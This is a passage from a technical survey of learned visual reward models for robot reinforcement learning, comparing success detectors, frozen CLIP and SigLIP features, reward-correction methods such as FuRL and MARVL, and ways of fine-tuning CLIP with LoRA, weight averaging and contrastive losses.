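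The researchers trained on 560 robot videos for each of three tasks, such as opening a drawer, and tested on four new tasks, such as closing a drawer. A planner chose actions by predicting a video of each action's outcome and scoring the video. The table shows the average success rate as the researchers added human videos. DVD is an earlier method that judges whether two videos show the same task.

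| Training data | DVD | LIV, fine-tuned | Adapt2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot videos only | 19.0% | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Plus human videos of 3 tasks | 28.3% | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus human videos of 6 tasks | 31.9% | 38.8% | 69.3% |
| Plus human videos of 9 tasks | 40.1% | 39.0% | 67.0% |

With robot videos alone, Adapt2Reward was only 2 points better than LIV, so learning from failures transferred well only alongside human videos. DVD and LIV also received no failed videos, so a comparison that varied how the same model used failures is fairer. In that comparison, failure prompts did better than binary cross-entropy, which did better than leaving out failures. The four test tasks were new to the robot, but the model's earlier fine-tuning on human videos had covered actions such as closing a drawer.

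In a separate test, Yang, Chen and colleagues trained on robot videos of the four target tasks in one simulated scene, then changed the scene's colours, camera angle and object positions. Adapt2Reward beat the best alternative by more than 28% on average across the original scene and three altered ones.

They also trained policies with reinforcement learning on 68 tasks in another simulator, with robot videos from only 12 of those tasks. They describe the robot data once as 500 videos per task and once as 500 successes and 500 failures, so the total could be from 1,000 to 12,000 videos. On most tasks, the policies matched or exceeded those trained on a hand-written success signal. Changing the camera lowered success rates by at most 12 percentage points on the four tasks they report, but adding unrelated objects lowered the success rate for pushing a box onto a book from 93% to 61%. All of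 these results come from simulation.

### Small label sets and generative models

A generative vision-language model produces text, so researchers can ask it whether an attempt succeeded and use the answer as the reward. Unlike CLIP, it can process the image and the question together before it answers. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a generative model with 3 billion parameters, for this purpose. They used 546,887 trajectories (recorded attempts) from the simulated house and 101,789 from a real robot inserting and removing gears, which is far more data than most robotics teams have.

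In the house, Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 83.4% on new attempts at familiar tasks but only 59.3% on new tasks. A specialised classifier trained on the same data scored 49.9% on the new tasks, no better than guessing. For the gears, small image classifiers, one per task and with no language input, were 97% to 99% accurate under familiar conditions, compared with 82% to 96% for Flamingo. When Du and colleagues switched to a different camera, the classifiers lost 12 to 48 points, while Flamingo lost 4 to 8.

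Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, tested how little data a generative model needs. The short study fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 to judge whether a robot had swept a cloth to the left side of a table. UR5 is the robot in the test, and Bridge is a dataset recorded elsewhere with a different robot:

| Fine-tuning trajectories | Balanced accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
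|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 30% | 73% |
| 5 UR5 | 92% | 2% | 14% |
| 25 UR5 | 95% | 2% | 8% |
| 400 Bridge | 52% | 2% | 94% |
| 25 UR5 and 400 Bridge | 90% | 3% | 17% |

Five trajectories from the target setting were much more useful than 400 from another. After training only on Bridge, the model classified almost everything as a failure, and adding Bridge to the UR5 data made the model slightly worse. Rewording the question reduced accuracy by 1 point, but image changes such as rotation and blur reduced it by 20 points.

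The low false-positive rates come from an easy test. Its failure examples were frames from successful trajectories, and Luo excluded the last 10 frames of each trajectory. The test therefore contained no real failed attempts and few images resembling near misses.

In *Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy*, Yang, Mark and colleagues (2023) tested the same kind of model on attempts by a policy that was still learning. For their system, RoboFuME, they fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on 50 demonstrations of each task, 50 of the reverse task that resets the scene, fewer than 20 failed trajectories, and recordings from Bridge. Across three real-robot tasks, the model wrongly accepted 1% to 6% of failures and missed 60% to 81% of successes. Precision ranged from 15% to 92% and was lowest on a task where successes were rare.

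The labelling rule may have caused some of the missed successes. It marked only the last three frames of each demonstration as successful, so a cloth that was already in place five frames before the end counted as a failure. Even so, two to four hours of practice raised the success rate for putting a lid on a pot from 40% to 95%, and the other four tasks each improved by 15 to 20 points. The policy was also trained to stay close to the demonstrations, which made it less likely to exploit false positives.

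Fine-tuned detectors still transfer poorly. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, and the best reached an average balanced accuracy of 77%. General-purpose models did better than models built to detect failures, and accuracy was close to chance when success depended on fine physical contact. In *TOPReward* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model that was not trained on success labels correctly ranked 96.5% of success-failure pairs, versus 93.0% for a smaller model trained to detect success. Success labels may therefore become less necessary as generative models improve.

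### Classifiers on frozen CLIP and SigLIP features

The results for generative models do not transfer directly to CLIP-style models, whose text encoders may handle new instructions less well. The benefit of a few in-domain examples is more likely to carry over. MiniGPT-4 connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model, so Luo's result suggests that the frozen image features already distinguished finished tasks from unfinished ones. A small classifier might be able to use the same information in CLIP's image features.

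Two studies from 2026 tested this more directly. Zhang, Nie and colleagues took 1,400 successful and failed trajectories from a simulated benchmark and gave every frame of a failure a target of 0. For a success of length $T$, the target at frame $t$ was $0.99^{T-1-t}$, which rises to 1 at the end. They then fitted a linear function to several kinds of frozen features and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the function explained:

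| Features | New attempts at familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| DINOv2, trained without text | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |

CLIP's features clearly contain information about success, but an untrained random projection captured most of the same variation. The comparison with DINOv2 also suggests that training on captions gave CLIP no advantage here.

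Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, trained a classifier on frozen SigLIP 2 features from about 30,500 real-robot episodes. Given the whole video and the instruction, it predicted whether the episode succeeded with 90.3% accuracy, compared with about 67% for always choosing the more common outcome. Accuracy was about the same with features from two encoders trained without captions, at 90.5% and 90.6%.

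Neither study used its CLIP or SigLIP classifier as a reward for reinforcement learning. That would be a harder test, because a policy can fail in ways the labelled data doesn't include.

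## Correcting the reward while the policy learns

To cover failures missing from the recorded data, researchers can keep adapting the reward as the policy trains. For example, if the policy learns to hover beside a shut door, they can add images of the hovering gripper to the training data as failures.

Fu and colleagues took this approach in FuRL, their 2024 method for tasks that already have a sparse reward. FuRL trains the policy and the reward together, and the sparse reward supplies the success labels.

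### Two projection heads and a ranking loss

FuRL leaves both of LIV's encoders frozen and adds a projection head to each. A head is a two-layer network that turns an embedding into 64 numbers. If $h_I$ is the image head and $h_L$ the text head, the similarity and the full reward are

$$r_t^{\text{sim}}=\cos\big(h_I(f(o_t)),\,h_L(g(l))\big),\qquad r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+0.05\,r_t^{\text{sim}}.$$

The heads learn from pairs of frames in which one frame, $o^+$, should score higher than the other, $o^-$. Each pair has the ranking loss

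$$\ell(o^+,o^-)=\max\big(0,\;r^{\text{sim}}(o^-)-r^{\text{sim}}(o^+)+\delta\big),$$

where the margin $\delta$ is 0.10. Suppose a frame from a success scores 0.22 and a frame from a failure scores 0.25. The loss is $0.25-0.22+0.10=0.13$. Training raises the success's score and lowers the failure's until the success leads by 0.10. The loss is then 0, and the pair has no further effect.

FuRL uses three kinds of pair:

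1. A frame from a successful attempt should score higher than a frame from a failed one.
2. Within a successful attempt, a frame should score higher than the frame 10 steps earlier.
3. Before any attempt has succeeded, a frame from a failed attempt should score higher than another if its embedding is closer, by at least 0.2, to the embedding of a goal image showing the finished task.

Every frame of a successful attempt counts as a success, even the first, in which the arm has not moved. Failed attempts start with much the same image, so the loss raises that image's score in some pairs and lowers it in others, and the two effects largely cancel. The same happens with images of a gripper approaching the handle, which appear in both successes and failures. Images that occur only in failures, such as a gripper in its final position beside a shut door, most need lower scores, and the loss lowers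 them with no offsetting increase.

Like InfoNCE, this loss doesn't set an absolute level for the scores. Fu and colleagues found that the corrected score was generally higher near the goal during an expert's button press. Zhou and colleagues plotted FuRL's reward for the same task and took its negative values as a sign that images and text were still misaligned. Because the loss only ranks scores, a negative value is not an error in itself, but the dips in their curve are errors.

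### Getting the first success

The most useful pairs need at least one successful attempt, and a wrong reward can keep the policy from succeeding. If the policy settles into hovering beside the door, every attempt fails and the heads have no successful attempts to train on.

The goal image helps somewhat at this stage, but the same frozen image encoder measures similarity to it. An arm in its final position beside a shut door may look very similar to the goal image, so ranking failures by that similarity could reinforce the hovering.

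Fu and colleagues therefore added relay exploration, in which two agents take turns controlling the arm. One learns from the full reward, including the similarity. The other learns only from the task reward. Both use soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages varied actions and can learn from data collected by another agent. The procedure is as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, pick a turn length of 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps at random.
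2. Let the agents alternate turns of that length until the episode ends.
3. Store all the frames in a shared buffer, and train each agent on them with its own reward.
4. Once the buffer contains 2,500 frames from successful attempts, stop the relay and let the agent with the full reward act alone.

The second agent has no particular incentive to hover, because it gets the same reward whatever it does until the first success. It may also start its turn close to the door, because a fuzzy reward can bring the gripper there. Varied movements near the door are more likely to catch the handle than movements from the arm's starting position.

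### Results on Meta-World

Fu and colleagues tested FuRL on ten Meta-World tasks, with five runs of a million steps per task. The policies received the positions of the arm and objects as input, so only the reward depended on images. With the goal in a fixed position throughout each run, the average success rates were:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Similarity reward alone | 0% |
| Task reward alone | 37% |
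| Task reward plus unadapted LIV reward | 28% |
| The same, with relay exploration | 54% |
| FuRL without the goal image | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the unadapted LIV reward lowered the average success rate. On the door task, success fell from 50% to 0%. Relay exploration raised it to 80% without correcting the reward, and FuRL raised it to 100%. Across all ten tasks, relay exploration added 26 points and correcting the reward added another 22, of which the goal image contributed 6.

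The individual figures are coarse. With a fixed goal, each run ends in a policy that either always succeeds or always fails, so the goal image's 6 points amount to three of the 50 runs. (The 50% for the door cannot come from five such runs, so the 37% average may be off by a point.)

In a separate ablation, removing the relay made FuRL fail completely on the button and door tasks. Removing the correction made learning worse on every task tested.

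With CLIP in place of LIV, FuRL raised average success from 38% to 70%. The 38% baseline used the task reward and the unadapted CLIP reward but no relay, so the increase combines the effects of the relay and the correction. Unadapted CLIP did not trap the agent at the door as LIV had, and the agent learned to open it in 60% of runs. With unadapted CLIP, the agent failed to open a drawer or press a button, while FuRL reached 80% success on both tasks.

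The advantage was smaller when the goal moved between attempts:

| Training method | Success with random goals |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 49.8% |
| With LIV reward and relay exploration | 57.4% |
| FuRL | 64.6% |

About two thirds of FuRL's drop from 76% came from one task, pushing a small cylinder to a goal, where success fell from 80% to 6%. An expert policy grasped the cylinder before moving it, but FuRL's policy just pushed it. Pushing worked less well when the goal was far away or the cylinder tipped over and rolled. The arm also sometimes hid the cylinder or the goal from the camera.

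No method ever solved the two remaining tasks, inserting a peg from the side and placing a puck at a goal. Both require the arm to grasp an object and carry it, and the sparse reward gives no credit for the grasp alone. The relay can help an agent escape a bad position, but it cannot correct the reward if neither agent ever succeeds.

Fu and colleagues also trained a variant without pretrained embeddings, which did worse than FuRL but better than the task reward alone. So some of FuRL's benefit comes from the exploration and the success labels, and doesn't require an image-text encoder.

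### The task reward still defines the task

FuRL uses the task reward to identify successful attempts, so it can speed up learning, but someone must still specify what counts as success. In Meta-World, a program checks the objects' positions to determine success. On a real robot, a person or a reliable detector would have to judge the attempts. Fu and colleagues tested FuRL only in simulation.

Any gap in the success check also carries over to the corrected reward. The check counts the cylinder as delivered however it reached the goal, so the labels did not favor grasping over shoving. A more detailed sentence would not change those labels.

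The sentence has a limited role in any case, because Fu and colleagues trained separate heads for each task, and each task had only one sentence. Its embedding is the same at every step, so the text head can map it to whatever output fits the success labels. In the main comparison, passing LIV's embeddings through random, untrained heads lowered success only from 28% to 24%, although those heads should have destroyed most of the match between images and text.

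The wording of the instruction still made some difference. On two tasks, replacing the instruction with the word "None" usually slowed learning, while "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" worked better than "Open a drawer". Fu and colleagues suggest that a detailed sentence helps the agent first succeed earlier.

The need for successes may also limit FuRL on harder problems. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FuRL on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Its average return for walking was 1.64, compared with 927 for their own method. They suggest that FuRL rarely found the good attempts it needed to correct its reward.

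That is probably not the whole explanation. On the standing task, FuRL scored 30, whereas SAC with the task reward alone scored 582. Without successes, the similarity would stay uncorrected, but the much lower score suggests that something also interfered with learning from the task reward. One possible cause is the uncorrected similarity. Another is that, to make the experiment feasible, Luo and colleagues changed how often FuRL updated its reward.

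### How much weight to give the similarity

With a weight of 0.05, the similarity can change the reward by at most 0.05 in either direction, so a successful step is worth at least 0.9 more than an unsuccessful one, however wrong the encoder is. But before the first success, the task reward is the same at every step, so even a small similarity reward can determine where the agent goes. This is how LIV's reward could trap the agent at the door.

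In the drawer and button tasks with random goals, Fu and colleagues varied the weight given to the similarity. Large weights usually did poorly because the similarity distracted the agent from the task reward. Small weights sometimes made learning slower or less consistent.

They also subtracted 1 from the task reward at every step, which matters if success ends the episode. Otherwise, a gripper hovering at a similarity of 0.30 for 100 steps would earn $100\times0.05\times0.30=1.5$, ignoring discounting, while finishing the task would earn only about 1. The subtraction lowers the total for hovering to −98.5, so the agent does better by finishing quickly.

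Potential-based shaping offers a firmer guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) adds the standard shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(o_{t+1})-\Phi(o_t)$, to the task reward, where the potential $\Phi$ is a learned score for each image. If $\Phi$ is 0 in every terminal state, the best policies stay the same even when $\Phi$ changes during training, so this form of reward is well suited to a score that is continually corrected.

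Müller and Kudenko learned $\Phi$ from a generative vision-language model's judgements about which of two images was closer to the goal. The judgements were 48% to 75% accurate on seven tasks, compared with about 50% for always choosing the same image. When the researchers added a reward learned from such judgements directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. With the potential-based version, the policy learned faster on all five than with the task reward alone.

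They then replaced the model's judgements with artificial ones of known accuracy on the door-opening task. Policies still learned to open the door when every judgement was wrong, although early training tended to be slower than with the task reward alone. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a bad potential can still steer the gripper away from the handle and delay the first success.

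The similarity from FuRL's heads could serve as $\Phi$, but Fu and colleagues did not test this. Each correction would also change the reward for past steps, leaving the stored rewards out of date. Müller and Kudenko handle this by recalculating the rewards in the agent's buffer after every update.

### Correcting the encoder beforehand

MARVL (Zhou et al., 2026) corrects most of the reward before the policy starts training, so it doesn't need an early success. It still adds 0.05 times a similarity-based score to the sparse task reward, but calculates that score differently.

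The first change is to make CLIP less sensitive to the camera's position. The researchers took frames from random arm movements and rendered each scene from several viewpoints, for a total of 500 images. They then trained two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one to represent the scene and the other to represent the viewpoint. A decoder had to reconstruct an image from the scene embedding of one picture and the viewpoint embedding of another. It can do this only if the scene embedding contains the positions of the arm and objects and the viewpoint embedding contains the camera angle. An InfoNCE term kept the scene embeddings aligned with text. After about two hours of training, they discarded the viewpoint encoder.

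MARVL also divides a task into stages, each with a sentence and a goal image. For each stage, let $\mathbf d$ be the vector from the embedding of the starting image, $\mathbf e_0$, to that of the goal image. The current image's embedding can then be written as

$$\mathbf e_t=\mathbf e_0+c_t\mathbf d+\boldsymbol\epsilon_t,$$

where $c_t$ measures how far the image has moved towards the goal and $\boldsymbol\epsilon_t$ contains every change at right angles to that direction. MARVL keeps $c_t\mathbf d$ and shrinks $\boldsymbol\epsilon_t$ to a fifth of its size. It modifies the text embedding in a similar way, as in goal-baseline regularization, then computes the cosine similarity of the two results.

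This removes much of the irrelevant variation, but it would not by itself remove the near miss at the door. The gripper moves between the starting and goal images, so part of $\mathbf d$ represents its movement. A gripper that reaches its final position without moving the door would still make some progress along $\mathbf d$. Dividing the task into stages should help, because the agent has to match an intermediate image before it can earn reward for the next stage.

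Finally, MARVL suppresses low scores. If $s_t$ is the similarity after these steps, the score becomes

$$\sigma\big(100\,(s_t-\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the 97th percentile of the similarities from the first 10,000 training steps. A similarity 0.02 above $\theta$ gives a score of 0.88, while one 0.05 below it gives less than 0.01. The agent therefore gains almost nothing from the small similarities that random movement produces. Removing this threshold slowed learning on the door task and made performance collapse on the button task.

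On eight Meta-World tasks, MARVL learned faster and reached higher success rates than FuRL, unadapted LIV or the relay alone. It matched Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on button pressing and window closing, and did better on pushing and door opening. Zhou and colleagues report these results as learning curves over five runs, without a table of average success rates.

The comparison may favour MARVL, which had a hand-collected goal image for each stage, whereas FuRL normally uses one per task. The researchers also list a ranking margin of 0.25 for FuRL instead of the original 0.10, although they describe the baseline settings as unchanged. The goal images may not require much manual work. MARVL still performed well when a language model wrote the stages and an image generator drew the goals, though with more variation during training.

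Separating scene from viewpoint also seems to help beyond Meta-World. MARVL kept a high success rate on tasks in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and visual style, without adapting the encoder further. Performance dropped sharply with the original CLIP encoder. But MARVL does not update the encoder when the policy encounters a new false positive, so it relies on the threshold, the stages and the task reward to limit the error's effect.

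### Refining the reward without success labels

Other methods update the reward during training without a success signal. They need some other source of information about which scores are wrong.

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses expert videos to train a model that predicts how much of a task is complete. The model receives a starting image, a current image and, instead of a sentence, a goal image. As in ReWiND, the training target comes from the frame's position in the video. The prediction, minus a penalty for uncertainty, replaces the environment's reward.

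During reinforcement learning, the researchers lower the model's predictions for images from the policy's own attempts, a step they call push-back. If the model predicts 0.80 for one of these images, the new target is 90% of that, or 0.72. The model also continues to train on the expert videos, which keeps scores high for images that look like the expert's. Those videos do not show a gripper hovering beside a shut door, so the score for such an image can keep falling.

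Across six Meta-World tasks, push-back helped most on opening a door and using a hammer. But on a simple reaching task, the policy did well after about a tenth of training and then got worse. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour that had become almost as good as the expert's. Adversarial methods such as VICE face the same risk when they treat the policy's images as failures. Knowing when to turn push-back off would require a way to recognise that the policy now succeeds, which is the information FuRL gets from the task reward. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) uses a variant of push-back that pulls these predictions towards zero with high uncertainty.

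*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo et al., 2025) presents REDS, a method that labels the policy's attempts automatically. REDS uses CLIP's encoders with a transformer that processes several frames. It starts from expert demonstrations divided into subtasks, such as reaching the door handle and then pulling the door. After training an agent on the current reward, REDS adds that agent's attempts to the data and retrains the reward.

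To label an attempt, REDS compares its frames with the description of the current subtask. If the similarity falls below a threshold derived from the similarities in the expert demonstrations, REDS marks the subtask as failed and assigns the rest of the attempt to that subtask, so later frames can't earn the reward for further progress. People don't have to label each attempt, but the labels depend on the learned similarity, so a near miss that scores above the threshold would enter the new training data as progress.

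*MVR* also learns from an encoder's own scores. Luo and colleagues record the policy from four viewpoints and use a frozen video-text encoder to score the recordings against the task description. A small network learns to reproduce the encoder's preferences from the simulator's state. The agent then gets a penalty for states that this network rates below those in the agent's highest-scoring attempts so far.

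This penalty shrinks as the policy improves. In successful attempts at a sitting task, its average size over the last 100 steps fell to about 23% of its early value. The task reward then has more influence, which limits the harm from a wrong similarity. The task reward was also essential from the start. In one test, agents trained on the visual reward alone had returns below 10 on all four tasks, compared with more than 700 for the full method.

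Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, use known properties of the task instead of labels. Their method, SAFT, trains small additions to a CLIP-style image encoder while the policy learns from the similarity reward alone. For a pole balanced on a cart, a tilt of 15 degrees to the left is as bad as the same tilt to the right, so an image and its mirror image should get the same score. The loss is

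$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{std}(\text{scores of equivalent images})-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{std}(\text{scores of different images}),$$

where each group also includes the original image. The first term makes equivalent images score alike. The second keeps the encoder from achieving this by giving every image the same score.

An alternative loss makes the reward change in proportion to the simulator's state. It suits a task like MountainCar, where the car's position is a good indicator of its progress. It would suit the door task less well, because a tiny movement can determine whether the gripper holds the handle or misses it.

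Koussios and colleagues measured each reward's EPIC distance from the correct reward before and after this training:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Drive up a hill | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Reach with a robot arm | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Turn a cube in a robot hand | 0.30 | 0.26 |

With refinement, the reward's correlation with the correct reward rose from about 0.63 to 0.85 on the pole task, but only from about 0.76 to 0.80 on reaching. Policies also learned faster with the refined rewards.

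Neither loss specifies which of two different images should score higher. That ranking has to come from the encoder, so SAFT could make a reward more consistent while still scoring a near miss above a success. In the main experiments, the encoder already ranked images roughly correctly, because Koussios and colleagues had first trained it on the correct reward until it could partly solve each task. SAFT received no further information about the correct reward, and the unrefined encoder in the comparison had the same initial training. The results therefore support using SAFT to improve a reward that already works to some extent, but they provide little evidence about whether it would help a zero-shot reward that ranks images wrongly.

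## Choosing which weights to change

The methods so far differ in how much of the encoder they train. FuRL trained two small heads, CLIP-RLDrive trained only CLIP's last layer, and other methods updated the whole encoder. This choice limits which errors training can correct and affects how well the reward works for objects and sentences missing from the training data.

### From a threshold to the whole encoder

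The table lists six options, from least to most invasive. The counts are for ViT-B/32, a base-size CLIP model.

| What training changes | Numbers trained | What it can correct | Workable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | How high a score must be to earn a reward | Dozens of labelled attempts |
| Learned prompt | About 8,000 | The text embedding for the goal | 1–16 images per class |
| Projection head | About 262,000 | How image and text embeddings line up | 5,000 images |
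| LoRA | About 0.9 million | What the encoder extracts from an image, within limits | 1–16 images per class |
| Top layers | About 7 million per image layer | How the encoder combines details into one embedding | 500 captioned images |
| Whole encoder | 151 million | All of the above, and which details early layers detect | 1–16 images per class, with small steps |

The last column gives amounts of data that worked in some study, not minimums. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) tested prompt tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning of the encoder on ordinary image classification. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) used the 5,000 images, which are renderings of coloured shapes, to train and test a linear head. The 500 captioned images come from CLIP-RLDrive.

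A learned prompt replaces words in the goal sentence with vectors that training can adjust. Sixteen vectors of 512 numbers give 8,192 trainable numbers. The image embeddings stay the same, so training can only find a better direction to compare them with. A linear head on the text side multiplies the text embedding by a learned matrix, as a success classifier can, which adjusts the direction for every sentence at once. A nonlinear head on the image side, like FuRL's, is more flexible, but it receives only the finished embedding, so it cannot recover details that the embedding lacks.

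LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can change the embedding itself. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 4, $B$ is 768 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 768, so training adjusts only 6,144 numbers. Every layer of the encoder can have such an update, but each update can change its matrix in only four independent directions.

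### Why training can lower accuracy elsewhere

An encoder can overfit to details such as the colour of one door. It can also forget, meaning that training overwrites some of what it had learned about other images. Both are likely when the data covers only a few scenes, because the loss does not penalise a change that makes the scores for drawers worse if the data contains no drawers.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how this can happen even without noise in the data. As a small example of their argument, suppose an encoder describes an image by one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is how far a door is open and $x_2$ is how far a drawer is open. A head multiplies the feature by $v$ to give the score. The weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $v$ all start at 1, while the correct score is $2x_1+2x_2$.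 The training images show only the door.

Training the head alone sets $v=2$, which is also correct for the drawer. Training everything raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until each is about 1.41 and their product is 2, but $b_2$ stays at 1 because $x_2$ is 0 in every training image. A fully open door then scores 2 and a fully open drawer only 1.41, so a threshold of 1.5, chosen on door images, would reject the drawer. The original encoder scored the two equally, so one threshold would have worked for both.

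The same can happen with wordings. Training may move images of an open door towards the embedding of "the door is open" but not towards that of "the entrance is ajar".

Kumar and colleagues compared training all the weights with training only a linear head on ten pairs of datasets. They tested on images like the training data and on shifted images, which differed in style, source or location. Training all the weights gave higher accuracy on images like the training data (85% compared with 83%) but lower accuracy on the shifted images (59% compared with 66%). To fix this, they trained the head first and then all the weights. In the example above, the head would already be at 2, so there would be no error to push $b_1$ away from $b_2$. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on images like the training data and by 10 points on shifted ones.

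Full fine-tuning could still do better on shifted images when the original features were poor or the shift was small. This matters for robot rewards because CLIP's original features for a rendered gripper may be poor.

CLIP shows the same trade-off. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a base-size CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, raised its accuracy on that set from 63.4% to 75.9% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 48.7% to 44.2%. Accuracy rose on one of the five and fell on the other four.

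### Averaging weights and keeping the original loss

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, kept more of the original encoder by averaging its weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1.$$

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that does no better than one with random weights. But the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stayed high all along the line between their weights. Averaging improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, an equal mix gained 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lost at most 0.3 points on the original data. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known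 about the new setting.

Averaging is easy to try for a reward because it needs no further training and does not slow down scoring. With LoRA, it scales the update by $\alpha$, since $(1-\alpha)W+\alpha(W+BA)=W+\alpha BA$. The scores change with $\alpha$, so the threshold needs to be set again. Averaging also brings back some of the original encoder's mistakes, including any preference for near misses. These experiments measured classification rather than rewards.

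Another way to limit the damage is to keep the pre-training loss. *Finetune like you pretrain* turns each class label into a caption and continues CLIP's contrastive training on both encoders. Averaged over seven shifted datasets, this was 4.2 points more accurate than standard fine-tuning, which trains the image encoder and a classification head. It was also 1.8 points more accurate on familiar data. Training the text encoder with a classification loss worked less well, so the gain did not come just from training that encoder.

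The method also helped with small two-class datasets, which resemble success labels. It beat the alternatives by 4.4 points at judging the sentiment of text shown in an image and by 3.8 points at detecting tumour tissue. This suggests turning success labels into captions such as "the door is open" and "the door is shut" before fine-tuning. However, the original loss is not always enough, since LIV's added frame-order loss improved planning.

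### Few-shot results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers long preferred to train prompts, small heads or LoRA rather than all of CLIP, because they assumed that full training on a handful of images would overfit. Mrabah and colleagues traced much of this overfitting to the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. With very few images this estimate is too small, so the steps are too large. On three datasets with one image per class, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

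Across six datasets, Adam's average accuracy was 14.5%. Scaling down its learning rate so that the first step matched SGD's raised accuracy to 76.0%, slightly above SGD's 74.9%. In the main comparison, full fine-tuning with SGD beat LoRA, learned prompts and other small updates on average over 11 datasets. This held for three CLIP models and for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class.

The number of trained weights is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a method needs. A model can still overfit late in training. On a dataset of textures, the test loss was lowest about 70% of the way from the original weights to the final ones, which is another reason to try averaging.

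These tests used the same classes for training and testing, so they do not show how well the encoder handles new ones. Figures in *MMLoP* (2026) suggest that a method can do well on the classes it was trained on but badly on new ones. On one dataset, a LoRA version of CLIP reached 97.0% accuracy on the training classes but only 62.5% on new classes. *MMLoP*'s own method, which restricts learned prompts to low rank, reached 92.4% and 79.1%. On another dataset, however, its accuracy on new classes was 2 points below LoRA's.

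LoRA seems to make better use of extra data than prompt learning does. In *SD-LoRA* (2026), doubling the data from 8 to 16 images per class raised the standard LoRA method's average accuracy over 11 datasets from 80.3% to 83.0%. The accuracy of KgCoOp, a prompt-learning method, rose only from 76.0% to 77.3%.

CLIP can often already recognize the classes in such benchmarks. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by making CLIP unlearn the target classes before adaptation. It excludes training-free adapters because they depend on CLIP's existing accuracy and cannot add knowledge. Telling a near miss from a success may be closer to this harder setting, because the unadapted encoder often cannot do it.

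### Information that text cannot reach

Suppose two images show the same blocks, with the yellow one on the left in one image and on the right in the other. Let their embeddings be $\mathbf e_1$ and $\mathbf e_2$. For a goal sentence with embedding $\mathbf t$, the scores differ by

$$(\mathbf e_1-\mathbf e_2)\cdot\mathbf t .$$

This difference can be zero for two reasons. If $\mathbf e_1=\mathbf e_2$, the information is absent from the embedding, so no prompt or head can separate the images, however many labels are used to train it. If the embeddings differ but $\mathbf t$ is at right angles to their difference, the information is present but $\mathbf t$ does not capture it, and a better text vector would be enough to separate the images.

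Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's image embeddings contained information that its caption matching failed to use. They tested CLIP on images of two coloured shapes, each with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP picked the correct caption 58% of the time, little better than guessing. But a linear classifier trained on the image embeddings identified the colour of a given shape with 96% accuracy. Training a single matrix to transform the text embeddings raised caption accuracy to 95% without changing either encoder.

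The matrix also helped on real photographs, raising accuracy on a test of relations between objects from 63% to 82%. Fine-tuning all 151 million weights gave about the same accuracy (81%). The training data mattered as much as the matrix. Without captions made wrong by shuffling their words, accuracy was only 59%. The matrix slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary single-object images.

Left and right are harder. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten encoders on clean photographs of two objects. A linear classifier on the image embeddings identified which side an object was on with 65% to 94% accuracy, but scoring the images against a sentence did no better than chance. Rewording the sentence rarely helped; a search of a million captions found a pair that worked for only one encoder.

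On cluttered photographs, the embedding mostly lacked information about the side, and the linear classifier reached only 48% to 54%. That information was still available earlier in the network, where the encoder has a separate vector for each image patch. It gets lost when the encoder pools these vectors into a single embedding.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou recovered it with a readout that needs no training. For "A is to the left of B", it computes

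$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,\big(\mathbf p_j\cdot g(B)-\mathbf p_j\cdot g(A)\big),$$

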